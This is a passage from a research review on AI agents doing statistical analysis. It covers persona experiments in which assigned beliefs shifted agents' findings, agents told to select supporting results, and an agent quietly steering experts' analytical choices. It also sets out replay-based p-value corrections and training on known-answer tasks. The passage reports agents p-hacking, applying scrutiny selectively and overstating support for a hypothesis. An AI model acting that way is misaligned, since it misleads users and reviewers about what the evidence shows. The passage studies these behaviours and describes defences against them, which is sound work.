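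The 50 participants estimated how much an advisory programme had raised productivity on farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommended expanding or ending the programme. The analysis involved choices such as whether to measure yield per hectare or per dollar spent (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026). Participants did not know that the agent had an assigned preference. The agent had to argue for it honestly and, according to the German news report *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (KIberblick, 2026), change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

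Participants who had taken a side before the agent gave its view were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent argued for the other side than when it agreed with them. This is stronger evidence of influence than the 86% alone, because a participant with no opinion has no earlier view to give up when accepting a defensible suggestion.

The agent also had an assigned preference about the final recommendation, which shifted the recommendation by 17 points, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But the preferences on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Herdagdelen and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory. If the result holds up, an agent could largely determine a recommendation through technical choices, even if the expert made the final decision without its advice.

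The participants' own accounts would not have revealed this influence. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their explanations. They remembered most of their decisions correctly, but their accounts left out where the reasons had come from.

The trial was small, and according to KIberblick the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Participants may also have had less reason to argue with the agent because the client was invented. Still, an effect this large on the analytical decisions would rarely arise by chance (p < 0.001).

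IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, says that 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The agent may therefore have made individual analyses sounder while making different experts' analyses more alike.

If experts working alone divided evenly between two options on each decision, two of them would agree on a given decision half the time and on all four decisions about 6% of the time. If both worked with agents that had the same preferences, and each independently followed the agent 86% of the time, they would agree on a given decision 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²) and on all four 33% of the time. Someone comparing their reports might take the agreement as confirmation, although much of it came from one model.

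A second expert who uses the same model is a weaker check than one who works without it. A reviewer could write down the main choices before opening the agent's analysis, so that any later change of mind is visible. According to IT之家, the researchers suggest that agents present the best case for each option or ask for the user's view first.

These measures protect the reviewer's judgement about methods, but a false finding may involve no questionable method. Testers could measure how often experts accept such findings by giving them agents' reports on planted-null datasets, with and without the session logs, and counting how many of the false findings they approve.

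## Whether an assigned belief changes the finding

In the human study of immigration and social policy, teams tended to find effects that suited their own views. It is hard to tell whether those views caused the results, because an experimenter can't randomly assign political opinions to people. With AI agents, researchers can assign an opinion by adding a paragraph to the prompt. Three research groups tried this on the human teams' survey data and got conflicting results.

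### Opposed personas

Miao and colleagues wrote two personas (short descriptions of the character a model should adopt), one critical of immigration and one in favour of it. Both ended with the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and neither asked for a particular result. Twenty agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 received each persona.

Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, with all its earlier results available, and then chose one of the 100 models as its finding. A reviewer based on a different language model, GPT-5.4, rejected analyses with major errors, leaving 34 of the 40.

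The remaining agents tended to reach opposite conclusions. They estimated how much support for welfare programmes changes when a country's share of immigrants rises by one percentage point. The anti-immigration agents' estimates averaged 2.0 percentage points lower than the pro-immigration agents'. Among 42 human teams with a stated view on immigration, the gap was 2.8 points, so the agents' gap was about 72% as large.

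The agents' results differed more in statistical significance than the human teams' did. A z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and values beyond about 2 in either direction are significant at the 5% level. The average z-statistics of the two groups of agents were more than 4 apart, compared with 0.6 for the human teams. A reader who saw one report from each group of agents could easily find two confidently stated results that contradicted each other.

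Miao and colleagues also made a planted null by shuffling the immigration figures among the roughly 107 combinations of country and survey year. The gap between the personas shrank to 0.8 points but did not disappear. Both groups analysed the same shuffled data, so a chance pattern in the data alone can't explain why they differed. The gap was probably larger on the real data because the agents had more to choose from. In the real data, some measures of immigration tend to give negative estimates and others positive ones, whereas shuffling leaves only chance differences.

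Similar gaps appeared on three other questions. Agents with a pro-coffee persona estimated more favourable effects of coffee on health than agents with an anti-coffee persona. Agents assigned the belief that social media affects teenagers' mental health, or that the balance of gut bacteria affects body weight, reported larger effects than agents assigned a sceptical persona. On the immigration question, the gap also appeared when GPT-5.4 did the analysis, and when the researchers specified in advance the exact quantity to estimate.

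### How the personas drew apart

In the first round, the two groups of agents got nearly identical results on all four questions. The gap grew as the agents chose new models based on earlier results, and again when each agent picked its final model. The belief therefore affected both which analyses the agents tried and which one they reported.

Two logs show how this could happen. An anti-immigration agent found small negative estimates and noted that they meant "less welfare support". A pro-immigration agent with nearly the same estimates suspected "cross-country confounds" and decided to add fixed effects, which remove stable differences between countries. The bias lay in applying this extra scrutiny only when the result contradicted the agent's assigned belief. Adding fixed effects is a sensible precaution, and across all the agents' models it actually made a positive estimate slightly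 less likely.

The choice of immigration measure mattered most. With the other choices held constant, using the yearly flow of immigrants multiplied the odds of a positive estimate by 5.3, while using the stock of immigrants already in the country multiplied them by 0.11. Both measures are defensible, but the pro-immigration agents had 2.2 times the odds of using a flow measure.

Human reviewers mostly accepted such analyses. Miao and colleagues had three people with doctoral-level statistical training judge each of 40 reports from the four questions, without telling them that AI agents had written the reports. A majority found no major error in 31 of the 40. But the reviewers often disagreed with each other, so their approval is weak evidence that any particular analysis was sound.

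### A belief and an instruction

In *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's Codex, running on GPT-5.5. Each agent tested the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policy. It did this 20 times under each of three prompts, each time writing a plan, carrying out the analysis and writing a conclusion.

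The first prompt was neutral. The second told the agent that it was a social scientist who believed the hypothesis and therefore supported tougher immigration laws. The third assigned no belief but told the agent to explore defensible approaches and select the results that "most closely align" with the hypothesis.

| | Neutral | Assigned belief | Told to select supporting results |
|---|---|---|---|
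| Claude Code: estimates significantly negative | 18.7% | 18.6% | 26.0% |
| Claude Code: runs that concluded in favour of the hypothesis | 2 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Codex: estimates significantly negative | 23.4% | 26.5% | 24.7% |
| Codex: runs that concluded in favour of the hypothesis | 3 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The assigned belief had no clear effect on the estimates or the verdicts. But with 20 runs per prompt, the experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 50% in the share of favourable verdicts, and less chance of detecting a smaller rise. Claude Code's increase from two favourable verdicts to five could be due to chance or to a modest effect of the belief.

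Some methods did appear to change. The share of Claude Code's models that included Italy rose from 58% to 95%, and the share using ordinary least squares fell from 60% to 36%. In Codex's models, the use of fixed effects for both countries and years rose from 36% to 65%. But Alizadeh and colleagues compared 193 decisions, so chance alone could produce some large differences. Several of the changes also overlap, since Claude Code added a whole group of western countries at once. The researchers treat the changes as descriptive.

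The instruction to select supporting results had a much clearer effect on Claude Code, raising its rate of favourable verdicts from 10% to 90%. The share of its estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, a change that could be due to chance. Codex's verdicts barely changed.

### How a verdict can move when the numbers do not

An analyst with dozens of estimates needs a rule for reaching a verdict, such as accepting the hypothesis only if at least four of six estimates are negative and significant. Alizadeh and colleagues found such rules in 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans under the neutral prompt and in eight under the instruction to select. The number of conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan fell from ten to two.

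Without a rule, an agent can give more weight to the estimates that fit the hypothesis. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute most of the change in verdicts to agents avoiding rules in this way, but their counts suggest this is only part of the explanation. Under the instruction to select, 18 runs favoured the hypothesis and only 12 lacked a rule, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule also favoured it. Under the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule favoured it. Openly loosening a rule or threshold accounted for only three of the verdicts.

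Claude Code may instead have based its conclusions on the estimates that suited the request. Under the neutral prompt it ran an average of 53 models, and nearly a fifth of them gave significantly negative estimates, so a typical run already contained about ten results that supported the hypothesis. The agent could reach a favourable verdict by emphasising those. The comparison of coefficients would miss this because it covers every model in a run, including those the conclusion did not rely on.

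In one run, the AI analyst declared support because 16 of the 18 main estimates were negative, as expected. If the estimates were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, 16 or more would be negative less than once in a thousand times. But they came from the same countries and respondents, so one chance pattern could have made nearly all of them negative.

Claude Code was partly following its instructions, which told it to select supporting results. They did not tell it to conclude that the evidence as a whole supported the hypothesis.

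### The same personas on newer models

Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the persona experiment with the original prompts, after correcting the data file that Miao and colleagues had distributed. The file assigned some respondents to the wrong country and had the wrong survey questions in some outcome columns. These errors probably didn't cause the original result, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a large persona gap on both the faulty and the corrected data.

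The table gives the results on the corrected data, with the original experiment in the first row. The last column is the anti-immigration agents' average z-statistic minus the pro-immigration agents', so a negative number means the results followed the personas.

| Model | Anti-immigration agents with a significant negative effect | Pro-immigration agents with a significant positive effect | Difference in average z-statistic (95% interval) |
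|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, original experiment | 12 of 17 | 9 of 17 | −4.2 (−5.5 to −2.9) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, repeated | 13 of 18 | 9 of 19 | −4.5 (−5.3 to −3.7) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | None | None | 0.4 (0.1 to 0.8) |
| GPT-6-Luna | None | None | 0.2 (0.0 to 0.5) |

Gunsilius and colleagues took the −4.2 from a figure in the original paper, whose main text gives −5.7. Both numbers are far from the newer models' results, which differ slightly in the opposite direction from what the personas would predict.

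The disappearance of the persona effect in Sonnet 5.5 is unlikely to be chance. With Sonnet 4.6, 59% of the analyses that passed review were significant in the direction of the agent's persona. With Sonnet 5.5, none of 40 were, and the upper end of the 95% interval is 9%. Both sets of Sonnet 5.5 agents had average z-statistics near zero, so the model not only ignored its persona but also stopped reporting the strong effects that had made Sonnet 4.6's conclusions look firmly opposed.

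### A client with a stake in the answer

GPT-6-Luna had ignored its persona but reported a significant result in nearly every null dataset when asked for a compelling finding. Gunsilius and colleagues therefore gave it a more realistic request on the immigration data. The user in this request worked with groups that wanted more open immigration and kept hearing that immigration erodes support for social programmes. The user wanted a policy meeting brief that would "lead with the most compelling finding".

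This request produced the session described earlier, in which Luna led with the clearest negative estimate of the six. In countries where the immigrant share was ten percentage points higher, support for government help for the unemployed was 4.6 points lower on a 100-point scale. The finding strengthened the argument the client was trying to counter.

The client's position on immigration seems to have made little difference to which analysis Luna led with. Luna led with the same one in 13 of 20 runs for the pro-immigration client and 11 of 20 for a client who wanted less immigration. But the p-value did matter. When the researchers reran Luna on random subsets of the countries, it was 2.4 times more likely to choose that analysis on subsets where the p-value was no higher than the original 0.0123 than across all subsets.

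Luna can still produce one-sided results when the instruction is explicit. In another experiment, Gunsilius and colleagues gave it a set of 108 regressions and a rule for choosing among them, such as reporting the most negative result. Every run followed its rule exactly. The failed persona replication therefore shows only that stating a belief was not enough to steer the model towards a conclusion.

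### Why the three studies disagree

The strongest evidence that newer models resist personas better is the comparison between Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5.5, since the prompts, data and review stayed the same. The comparison doesn't show what changed in the model. Sonnet 5.5 may be better at separating an assigned opinion from the evidence, or it may use sounder methods that leave fewer significant results to report. All 40 of its analyses passed review, compared with 37 of 40 for Sonnet 4.6.

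The second explanation is less convincing for Luna. The researchers collected 811 analyses that it had run for clients on either side of the debate and for a nonpartisan client. About 12% had a z-statistic of −2.63 or lower, which is clearly significant. Luna could evidently find strong negative results in these data, but no anti-immigration agent based on it reported one in the persona experiment. The two tasks allowed different analyses, so this comparison only suggests that the request caused the difference.

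A change between model generations would not be unusual. Queen and Zou found that most of the claims they retested had expired or weakened substantially within 15 months of publication. By September 2026, 44% had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted and 6% had grown stronger. Zou also co-wrote the persona study with Miao and others. Its result did not hold on two newer models about four months after publication.

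That record is only a rough guide to any single finding. Most of the claims that no longer hold were about things earlier models did badly, such as counting letters or citing real papers, while those that lasted were mostly about preferences and judgement. A persona's effect on an analysis is arguably closer to preferences and judgement, so it was not certain to disappear. Queen and Zou also fitted trends across 20 models, whereas the persona experiment covers only two recent ones.

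Model generation can't fully explain the disagreement either. GPT-5.2-Codex is older than GPT-5.4, which showed a persona gap, yet it barely changed its answers in Rewolinski's experiment when a sentence expressed a strong belief. How the agents worked may matter as much as the models' age. Miao's agents had to search for ten rounds and could react to every result, so a small bias had time to build up. Alizadeh's agents wrote a plan before they began, so the belief had fewer chances to influence later choices. They could also search the web, where they might have found the original study of this question, which reported little support for the hypothesis.

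The studies also compared different estimates. Miao and colleagues used the single estimate each agent chose to report, while Alizadeh and colleagues used all the estimates from each run. If a belief affected only which estimate an agent reported, it would show up in Miao's comparison but not in Alizadeh's. This can't be the full explanation, because in Miao's experiment the average estimates across all the models tried had already diverged between agents with different beliefs by the tenth round.

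The difference between a belief and a goal explains more of the evidence. A persona gives the agent an opinion, but these personas also included instructions to be rigorous, so an agent that ignored the opinion was still doing its job. An agent told to select supporting results or find something compelling fails at part of the task if it ignores that request. In Bertran's experiments, too, instructions to search mattered much more than assigned beliefs.

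The optimistic sentence in Liu's returns experiment, however, did shift the verdicts of two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. That sentence cited prior research, whereas a persona's opinion about immigration offers no evidence. A model may have learned to disregard the opinion while still trusting a user's claim about earlier studies.

The failed replication compared estimates and not verdicts, so it also leaves open what verdicts newer models would write under a persona. Claude Opus 4.7 changed its verdicts while its estimates stayed much the same, but it was given an instruction, not a belief. To test whether a belief can have this effect on a newer model, researchers could give agents with opposite personas the same finished set of estimates and compare their conclusions. If the estimates came from shuffled data, the test would also show which persona was more likely to report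 a null result as a finding.

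## Detecting and correcting selection after the agent has finished

Gelman and Loken's argument about forking paths depends on what an analyst would have done with different data. That is hard to check in people, but an agent normally starts each session with no memory of the last one, so anyone with the original request can run it again on other data and see which analysis the agent chooses. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to detect whether an agent picked its finding because of the p-value, and to correct the p-value if it did. The method works on a finished analysis, so the user doesn't have to limit the agent's choices beforehand.

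### Rerunning the agent on parts of the data

The correction needs the original request, the data, and the program that the agent saved for its final analysis. Let u be the p-value that this program gives on the full dataset. The steps are:

1. Draw many random subsamples of the data, without using any row twice in the same subsample.
2. Run the saved program, unchanged, on every subsample.
3. Put the subsamples with a p-value of u or lower in a "favourable" group and all the others in a second group.
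4. Start a fresh copy of the agent on subsamples from each group, with the original request.
5. Count how often it chooses the original analysis again. Call this share a1 in the favourable group and a0 in the other.

If the agent would have chosen the analysis regardless of the result, a1 and a0 will be about equal. If a1 is clearly higher, the choice depended on the result.

Two runs rarely produce identical code, so step 5 needs a rule for what counts as the same analysis. Two analyses match if they test the same null hypothesis with the same statistical model, outcome and population. After each rerun, the agent writes down what it tested before it sees a description of the original analysis, so the description can't influence its choice of analysis. The agent then judges whether the two match.

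Running the saved program is much faster than rerunning the agent, which in some experiments took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the program took to run it. The researchers can therefore draw subsamples until the favourable group is large enough, and rerun the agent only on the subsamples they need. They also use a small pilot to decide how to divide the reruns between the groups, which cut the number required by a factor of three to five.

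### The corrected p-value

Suppose there is no effect and the chosen test is sound, so its p-value is uniformly distributed. The corrected p-value answers this question: among all the datasets on which the agent would report this analysis, in what share would the p-value be u or lower? Bayes' rule gives

Pr(p ≤ u | chosen) = Pr(p ≤ u) × Pr(chosen | p ≤ u) / Pr(chosen).

The first factor on the right is u, because the p-value is uniform, and the second is a1. The agent can choose the analysis in two ways: with a p-value of u or lower, which has probability u·a1, or with a higher one, which has probability (1 − u)·a0. The denominator is the sum of the two, so

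corrected p = u·a1 / (u·a1 + (1 − u)·a0).

Dividing this by u gives the selection multiplier, which is the ratio of the agent's probability of choosing the analysis when its p-value is at most u to its overall probability of choosing it. A multiplier of 1 leaves the p-value unchanged.

Gunsilius and colleagues illustrate the formula with an agent that chooses between two analyses, picking the first with probability 1 − p, where p is the first analysis's p-value. If there is no effect, the average of 1 − p is 1/2, so the agent picks the first analysis half the time. The probability that it picks this analysis and p is at most u is the integral of 1 − t from 0 to u, or u − u²/2. Dividing by 1/2 gives the probability that p is at most u when the agent picks this analysis, 2u − u². At u = 0.05 this is 0.0975, so a 5% test gives a false positive 9.75% of the time when the agent reports the first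 analysis.

The analyst who chose between teenagers and adults in the minimum-wage example had the same error rate because the selection rule is the same. An analyst who reports the smaller of two independent p-values reports the first one, p, whenever the second is larger, which happens with probability 1 − p.

For an example with rerun counts, suppose an agent reports p = 0.02. It chooses the same analysis in 30% of reruns in the favourable group and 10% of the others. The corrected p-value is

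(0.02 × 0.30) / (0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.10) = 0.006 / 0.104 ≈ 0.058.

The multiplier is about 2.9, and the result is no longer significant at the 5% level. If both shares had been 30%, the p-value would have stayed at 0.02.

If an agent reports an analysis only when it reaches p ≤ 0.05, its reported p-values under the null hypothesis are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. Multiplying them by 20 corrects for this selection, so a reported 0.03 becomes 0.60 and a reported 0.001 becomes 0.02. A small enough p-value can therefore be convincing evidence even from an agent that always p-hacks.

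### Three rules that give the same report

One experiment with known selection rules shows why the final report is not enough to make this correction. GPT-6-Luna followed one of three rules to choose among the 108 regressions mentioned earlier, which relate support for social policies to the share of immigrants in a country. On the full data, all three rules led it to report the same regression, with p = 0.026.

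| Rule | Same choice, favourable group | Same choice, other group | Multiplier | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always report this regression | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.026 |
| Report the most negative result | 16.1% | 11.5% | 1.38 | 0.035 |
| Report this regression if it is negative and significant, otherwise the most negative alternative | 99.0% | 4.5% | 14.31 | 0.366 |

A reader of the three reports would see the same estimate and p-value, but the result is reasonable evidence of an association under the first rule and hardly any evidence under the third.

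The second rule has a small multiplier, even though picking the best of 108 results looks like the most aggressive search. The regressions use overlapping countries and similar variables, so their p-values probably tend to be small or large together. When this regression has a small p-value, some of the others are likely to have even smaller ones.

Because the rules are mechanical, the researchers also applied them to 20,000 subsamples without an agent. This gave corrected p-values of 0.026, 0.038 and 0.350, close to those in the table, so 100 to 200 reruns per group were enough to estimate the correction. But both sets of figures come from subsamples, so their agreement doesn't show that a correction estimated on subsamples is right for the full dataset.

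### Tests with known effects

An earlier simulation, also without an AI agent, did check the correction against the exact answer for the full data. A program examined six independent outcomes with no effect. It reported the outcome with the smallest p-value 80% of the time and a random one otherwise, which should produce a false positive about 22% of the time at the 5% level. With 100 reruns per group, the replay method cut the false positive rate to 4.2% and reached the same decision as the exact correction in 98% of the 400 datasets.

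The researchers then applied the method to Luna's findings from the zero-effect employment trials, the placebo studies, and the trials in which the programme raised employment.

| Data | Significant by Luna's own p-value | Significant after replay | Significant in a test fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated trial, no effect | 98.0% | 5.1% | About 5% expected |
| Real studies with a placebo treatment | 97.1% | 5.9% | About 5% expected |
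| Employment raised by 6.2 points | 100% | 49.5% | 78.8% |
| Employment raised by 9.6 points | 100% | 87.9% | 99.0% |

The replay test is stricter than the corrected p-value alone. A limited number of reruns gives only an estimate of a1 and a0, so the test counts a result as significant only if the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval for the corrected p-value is below 0.05. Still, the theory guarantees only that the false-positive rate is at most 10% in large samples for a fixed number of reruns. This bound falls toward 5% as the number of reruns grows.

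The 5.1% is five of 99 datasets, with a 95% Wilson interval of 2% to 11%. In 19 of the 99, the method gave no answer because Luna never repeated its original analysis in any of the 640 reruns, and the researchers counted those results as not significant. Without them, the rate is five of 80, or 6.3%. That is still close to 5%, but users would get no corrected p-value for about one finding in five.

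Luna's median multiplier in these trials was 19 among the analyses it chose at least once in each group. This is close to the 20 expected from an agent that reports only significant analyses. The individual multipliers are imprecise, with a typical 95% interval from 7 to 44, so the match may be partly luck.

The method detected only about half of the smaller effects, 29 percentage points fewer than the test fixed in advance. Luna's choice of analysis accounts for 11 of those points, since its chosen analyses would detect the effect in only 68% of new datasets. The correction accounts for the other 18, probably in part because only 240 reruns per dataset leave a wide interval.

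The gain for a user is still large. Suppose 100 of 1,000 trials have the smaller effect and the rest have none. Luna's own p-values would give 100 true findings and 882 false ones. Replay would leave about 50 true and 46 false. The test fixed in advance would give 79 true and 45 false, so a user who knows which outcome matters should still name it beforehand.

### The immigration finding

In the session for the pro-immigration client, Luna found that support for helping the unemployed was lower in countries with more immigrants (p = 0.0123). To check this result, Gunsilius and colleagues drew random sets of 16 of the 46 countries, keeping all the respondents from each chosen country. They then reran Luna on 500 sets in each group.

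Luna chose the same analysis in 79 of the 500 favourable sets (15.8%) and 32 of the others (6.4%), which gives a multiplier of 2.42 and a corrected p-value of 0.0299. The upper end of the one-sided interval is also below 0.05, so the finding remains significant. Someone who read only the session log would have had reason to judge the finding more harshly, because Luna had openly picked the clearest of six results.

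There is reason to be cautious about this correction, because each set contained about a third of the countries. The full dataset is one on which Luna chose this analysis, so it may have unusual features that attracted the choice, and large subsamples inherit more of those features. The researchers prove that the resulting error in any selection probability is at most

√((m / 2n) × ln(1/ρ)),

where m is the number of units in a subsample, n the number in the full dataset, and ρ the overall probability that the agent chooses the analysis. With 16 of 46 countries and a ρ of about 6.5%, the rate the reruns suggest, the limit is 0.69. Probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so this guarantees very little. The real error may be far smaller, but the main evidence that the method works comes from the trials with no effect, which used subsamples a tenth the size of the dataset.

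### The minimum-wage data

The second application used data from a 1994 study by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger. They surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour. In their main regression, employment rose by 2.30 full-time-equivalent workers per restaurant in New Jersey, relative to Pennsylvania (p = 0.055).

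Gunsilius and colleagues asked agents for the "most statistically compelling finding" among the difference-in-differences analyses they could justify. One model, Luna, excluded managers from its employment measure, used a different standard error, and reported a rise of 2.97 workers (p = 0.025). The researchers then replayed Luna and three other models on subsamples of 150 restaurants.

| Agent | Original p-value | Same choice, favourable group | Same choice, other group | Multiplier | Corrected p-value (upper limit) |
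|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.025 | 12.6% | 7.2% | 1.72 | 0.043 (0.052) |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.028 | 23.4% | 12.7% | 1.79 | 0.051 (0.058) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.027 | 18.1% | 8.9% | 1.98 | 0.053 (0.062) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.041 | 90.2% | 90.4% | 1.00 | 0.041 (0.042) |

Sonnet's initial p-value was the weakest, but its result is the only one that passes the replay test. Sonnet nearly always chose the same analysis when rerun, and in 97% of reruns it did not lead with the most compelling result.

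Luna's selection shows in the two choices described earlier: whether to include separate baselines for the restaurant chains, and how to measure employment (full-time equivalents with or without managers, full-time employees only, or total headcount). The researchers recalculated each of Luna's final regressions with the options it had not chosen. Luna chose each option at least twice as often when that option gave the smallest p-value as when it didn't, and chose one option 12.6 times as often.

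The p-values Luna reported in these reruns also bunched just below 0.05. This suggests that Luna often stopped looking once a result was significant, like the researchers Simmons and colleagues simulated. An agent that always looked for the smallest possible p-value would produce a cluster of values near zero. Gunsilius and colleagues started from the original analysis and added Luna's changes one at a time. They found that the changes in specification, including the choice of employment measure, accounted for most of the bunching.

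A review of the final analyses would have missed this. GPT-6.1 Sol found no major methodological error in 98.5% of them, and the figure rose to 99.5% after Claude Opus 5.5 checked its reviews. The session logs, however, show that in 97.9% of the reruns Luna ran an analysis before it had written any script to a file, and that in 23.5% it edited its final analysis after starting to write the report.

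### When the correction can fail

The researchers call their first assumption "Trust your agent". The saved program has to do what the agent says it does, and the agent has to describe its analysis accurately and recognise when a rerun matches it. Small matching errors can change the corrected p-value substantially. In the simulated trials with no effect, Luna repeated its analysis in 10.1% of the favourable reruns and 0.31% of the others, so an original p-value of 0.02 is corrected to 0.40. If the agent also wrongly declared a match in 1% of the reruns that didn't match, the corrected value would fall to about 0.15. For the minimum-wage data, the researchers had GPT-6.1 Sol check the matches.

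The agent must also select similarly on a subsample and on the full data. Cutting a dataset to a tenth of its size shrinks a typical t-statistic to about a third, so a rival outcome with a clear effect in 2,000 people may be hard to notice in 200. An agent that would always prefer this rival in the full data might often pass over it in the subsamples, and the multiplier would then not reflect how the agent selects in the full data. More reruns can't fix this, because they only measure the subsample multiplier more precisely.

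The original analysis also has to recur. An agent asked to find something interesting may run a different analysis every time, leaving nothing to count. A narrower request helps but may not be enough, since Luna's 19 unrepeated analyses came from a trial in which the codebook already prescribed the basic method.

The data must consist of independent units, such as people, or countries with all their respondents kept together. This excludes time series, so the method could not correct the verdicts on Liu's monthly stock returns without further theory. The researchers also assume that the user wrote the request without looking at the data. In an ordinary session, a user may read a disappointing result and ask for another control variable. The user's choice is then part of the selection, and the method cannot return the user to the state they were in before they saw the result.

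The correction accounts only for selection, so it can't fix a bad test. If an agent studying class size always chose the same badly confounded regression, its multiplier would be 1 and the misleading p-value would not change.

Cost also limits the method. The simulated null trials took up to 640 reruns per finding, the immigration result took 1,000, and Luna's minimum-wage result took 3,000. Miao and colleagues report that one of their agents' analyses took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. At that price, 640 reruns would cost about $1,100 and 3,000 would cost about $5,000. This is affordable for a published claim that can't be tested on new data, but not for every question someone asks an agent.

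### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a different measure, the m-value, which doesn't require new versions of the data. It is based on how the result would vary across different analyses of the same dataset, whereas a p-value is based on how the result would vary if the same analysis were run on different datasets.

To estimate it, several agents with different personas analyse the same data and log every analysis they try. If T is the reported result and T′ a result drawn at random from this collection, then

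m = 2 × min{Pr(T′ ≤ T), Pr(T′ ≥ T)}.

A result lower than 98% of the others therefore has an m-value of about 0.04. Miao and colleagues call the procedure the Agentic Bootstrap.

They applied it to the human teams' study of immigration and social policy. Of the human analyses, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05 and 1.8% had one below 0.01. If people and agents had drawn their analyses from the same distribution, these shares would have been about 5% and 1%. The excess could mean that some teams reported selectively, or that the agents tried a narrower range of methods, as Gao and Xiao's agents seem to have done with the market data.

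The collection depends on which personas someone chooses to include. Suppose 20 of 1,000 logged results are at least as negative as the reported one, so m = 0.04. A researcher then adds an extreme anti-immigration persona that contributes 200 more analyses, 100 of them at least that negative. The count is now 120 of 1,200, and m rises to 0.20, although neither the data nor the reported analysis has changed. Miao and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. It is a serious weakness when the person making the claim also chooses the personas.

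Gunsilius and colleagues calculated an m-value of 0.23 for Luna's immigration finding, using the 811 analyses Luna had run for the different clients. The finding was therefore unremarkable among those analyses. An agent can still select a fairly ordinary result because of its p-value, so this doesn't conflict with the replay result.

An m-value also can't show whether an effect is real. If a null dataset contains a chance pattern that nearly every analysis picks up, a report of that pattern will have a high m-value and look unremarkable. But the m-value has the advantage that it can be applied to a finished human study, whose authors can't be replayed, and it needs far fewer agent sessions.

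### A check of 651 agent-written papers

Replaying an agent requires its request and its data, but a reader who has only finished papers can still look for bunching in the published results. In March 2026, the economist Scott Cunningham tried this with 651 papers from the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project, which *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026) describes as an open platform developed by the Social Catalyst Lab. According to Cunningham's introduction in Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35*, agents wrote the papers without human guidance, using real data to estimate the effects of policies.

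Cunningham had GPT-4o classify the papers' research designs, estimation methods, tables and figures. The agents relied overwhelmingly on difference-in-differences and imitated the field's usual style of presentation without being told to. According to Personal Learnings' *Scott's Mixtape*, an index of his newsletter, Cunningham later retracted the post's main claim, which was about p-hacking, as an artefact of rounding. Neither the check nor its retraction shows whether the agents p-hacked.

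Rounding can easily look like p-hacking. Suppose a table lists an estimate of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01. Their ratio is 2, just past the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. But the unrounded ratio could be anything from 1 to 5, and many papers with small rounded numbers will produce a cluster of ratios at exactly 2. Anyone who has the agents' code can avoid the problem by recalculating the p-values from unrounded numbers.

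Cunningham found more direct signs of selection in session logs. In another experiment, he gave 300 Claude agents minimum-wage data and primed some of them to expect job losses. Personal Learnings reports that the primed agents changed their statistical method, the years they covered and how they measured the treatment, and got more negative estimates. Their logs contained specifications they had abandoned because the results pointed the other way.

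## Training, preregistration and falsification as remedies

Replaying an agent takes a lot of compute and can't repair a faulty test. Other remedies apply earlier, and the simplest is the one-sentence 5% rule that Liu added to the instructions. Researchers have also trained a model to choose sound tests, preregistered an analysis before the release of the model that will run it, and proposed that agents try to refute claims instead of supporting them.

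### Training on tasks with a known answer

*Fisher-R1*, the source of the 425 hypothesis-testing tasks described earlier, also trains an agent to do such tasks, using simulated data. A language model drafted a simulation for each of 27 statistical methods, and the researchers varied the study description, the sample size and the effect, which could be zero, borderline or medium. This produced 8,642 tasks, some with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that the data are heavily skewed.

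The answer key holds the p-value and decision that a suitable test gives on the simulated data, not the true effect. When the true effect is zero, that test is still significant about 5% of the time, and the agent then earns its reward by reporting an effect. An agent that learned the tasks perfectly would therefore still have a false-positive rate of about 5%.

The paper doesn't report how often the right answer is not to reject the null hypothesis. If the three effect sizes are equally common, the zero-effect tasks alone put the share at about 32%. The borderline tasks, which are meant to be ambiguous, could raise it to around half.

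The researchers started from two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, with 7 and 14 billion parameters. The models first imitated 3,851 analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6 that had reached the right decision. They then attempted each new task eight times, and training reinforced the attempts that scored above the average of the eight. An attempt in the correct format earns

R = 0.9 × exp(−|z(p̂) − z(p\*)|) + 0.1 × c,

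where p̂ is the reported p-value, p\* is the one in the answer key, and c is 1 for the right decision and 0 for the wrong one. The function z converts a p-value into the matching z-statistic, which is 1.96 for p = 0.05, and caps it at 5.

In one training task, the agent compares the response times of two servers. The times are skewed, so the answer key uses a rank-based test, which gives p = 0.018. An ordinary t-test gives p = 0.071 and misses the effect. An agent that reported the t-test would score about 0.52 instead of 1.

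### How a few outliers create an effect

Outliers can cause the opposite error. GPT-5.4 noticed outliers but still fitted a linear regression when testing whether the number of mutations in a tumour is associated with the share of cancer cells in the sample. A few extreme tumours made the linear result highly significant, while Spearman's rank correlation was not significant.

For example, suppose 49 of 50 tumours show no correlation, and the last one lies ten standard deviations above the others' average on both measures. The ordinary correlation is 0.67, with a p-value below 0.000001. Spearman's method replaces each value with its rank, so the outlier ranks 50th on both measures. The correlation falls to 0.06, and the p-value rises to about 0.68.

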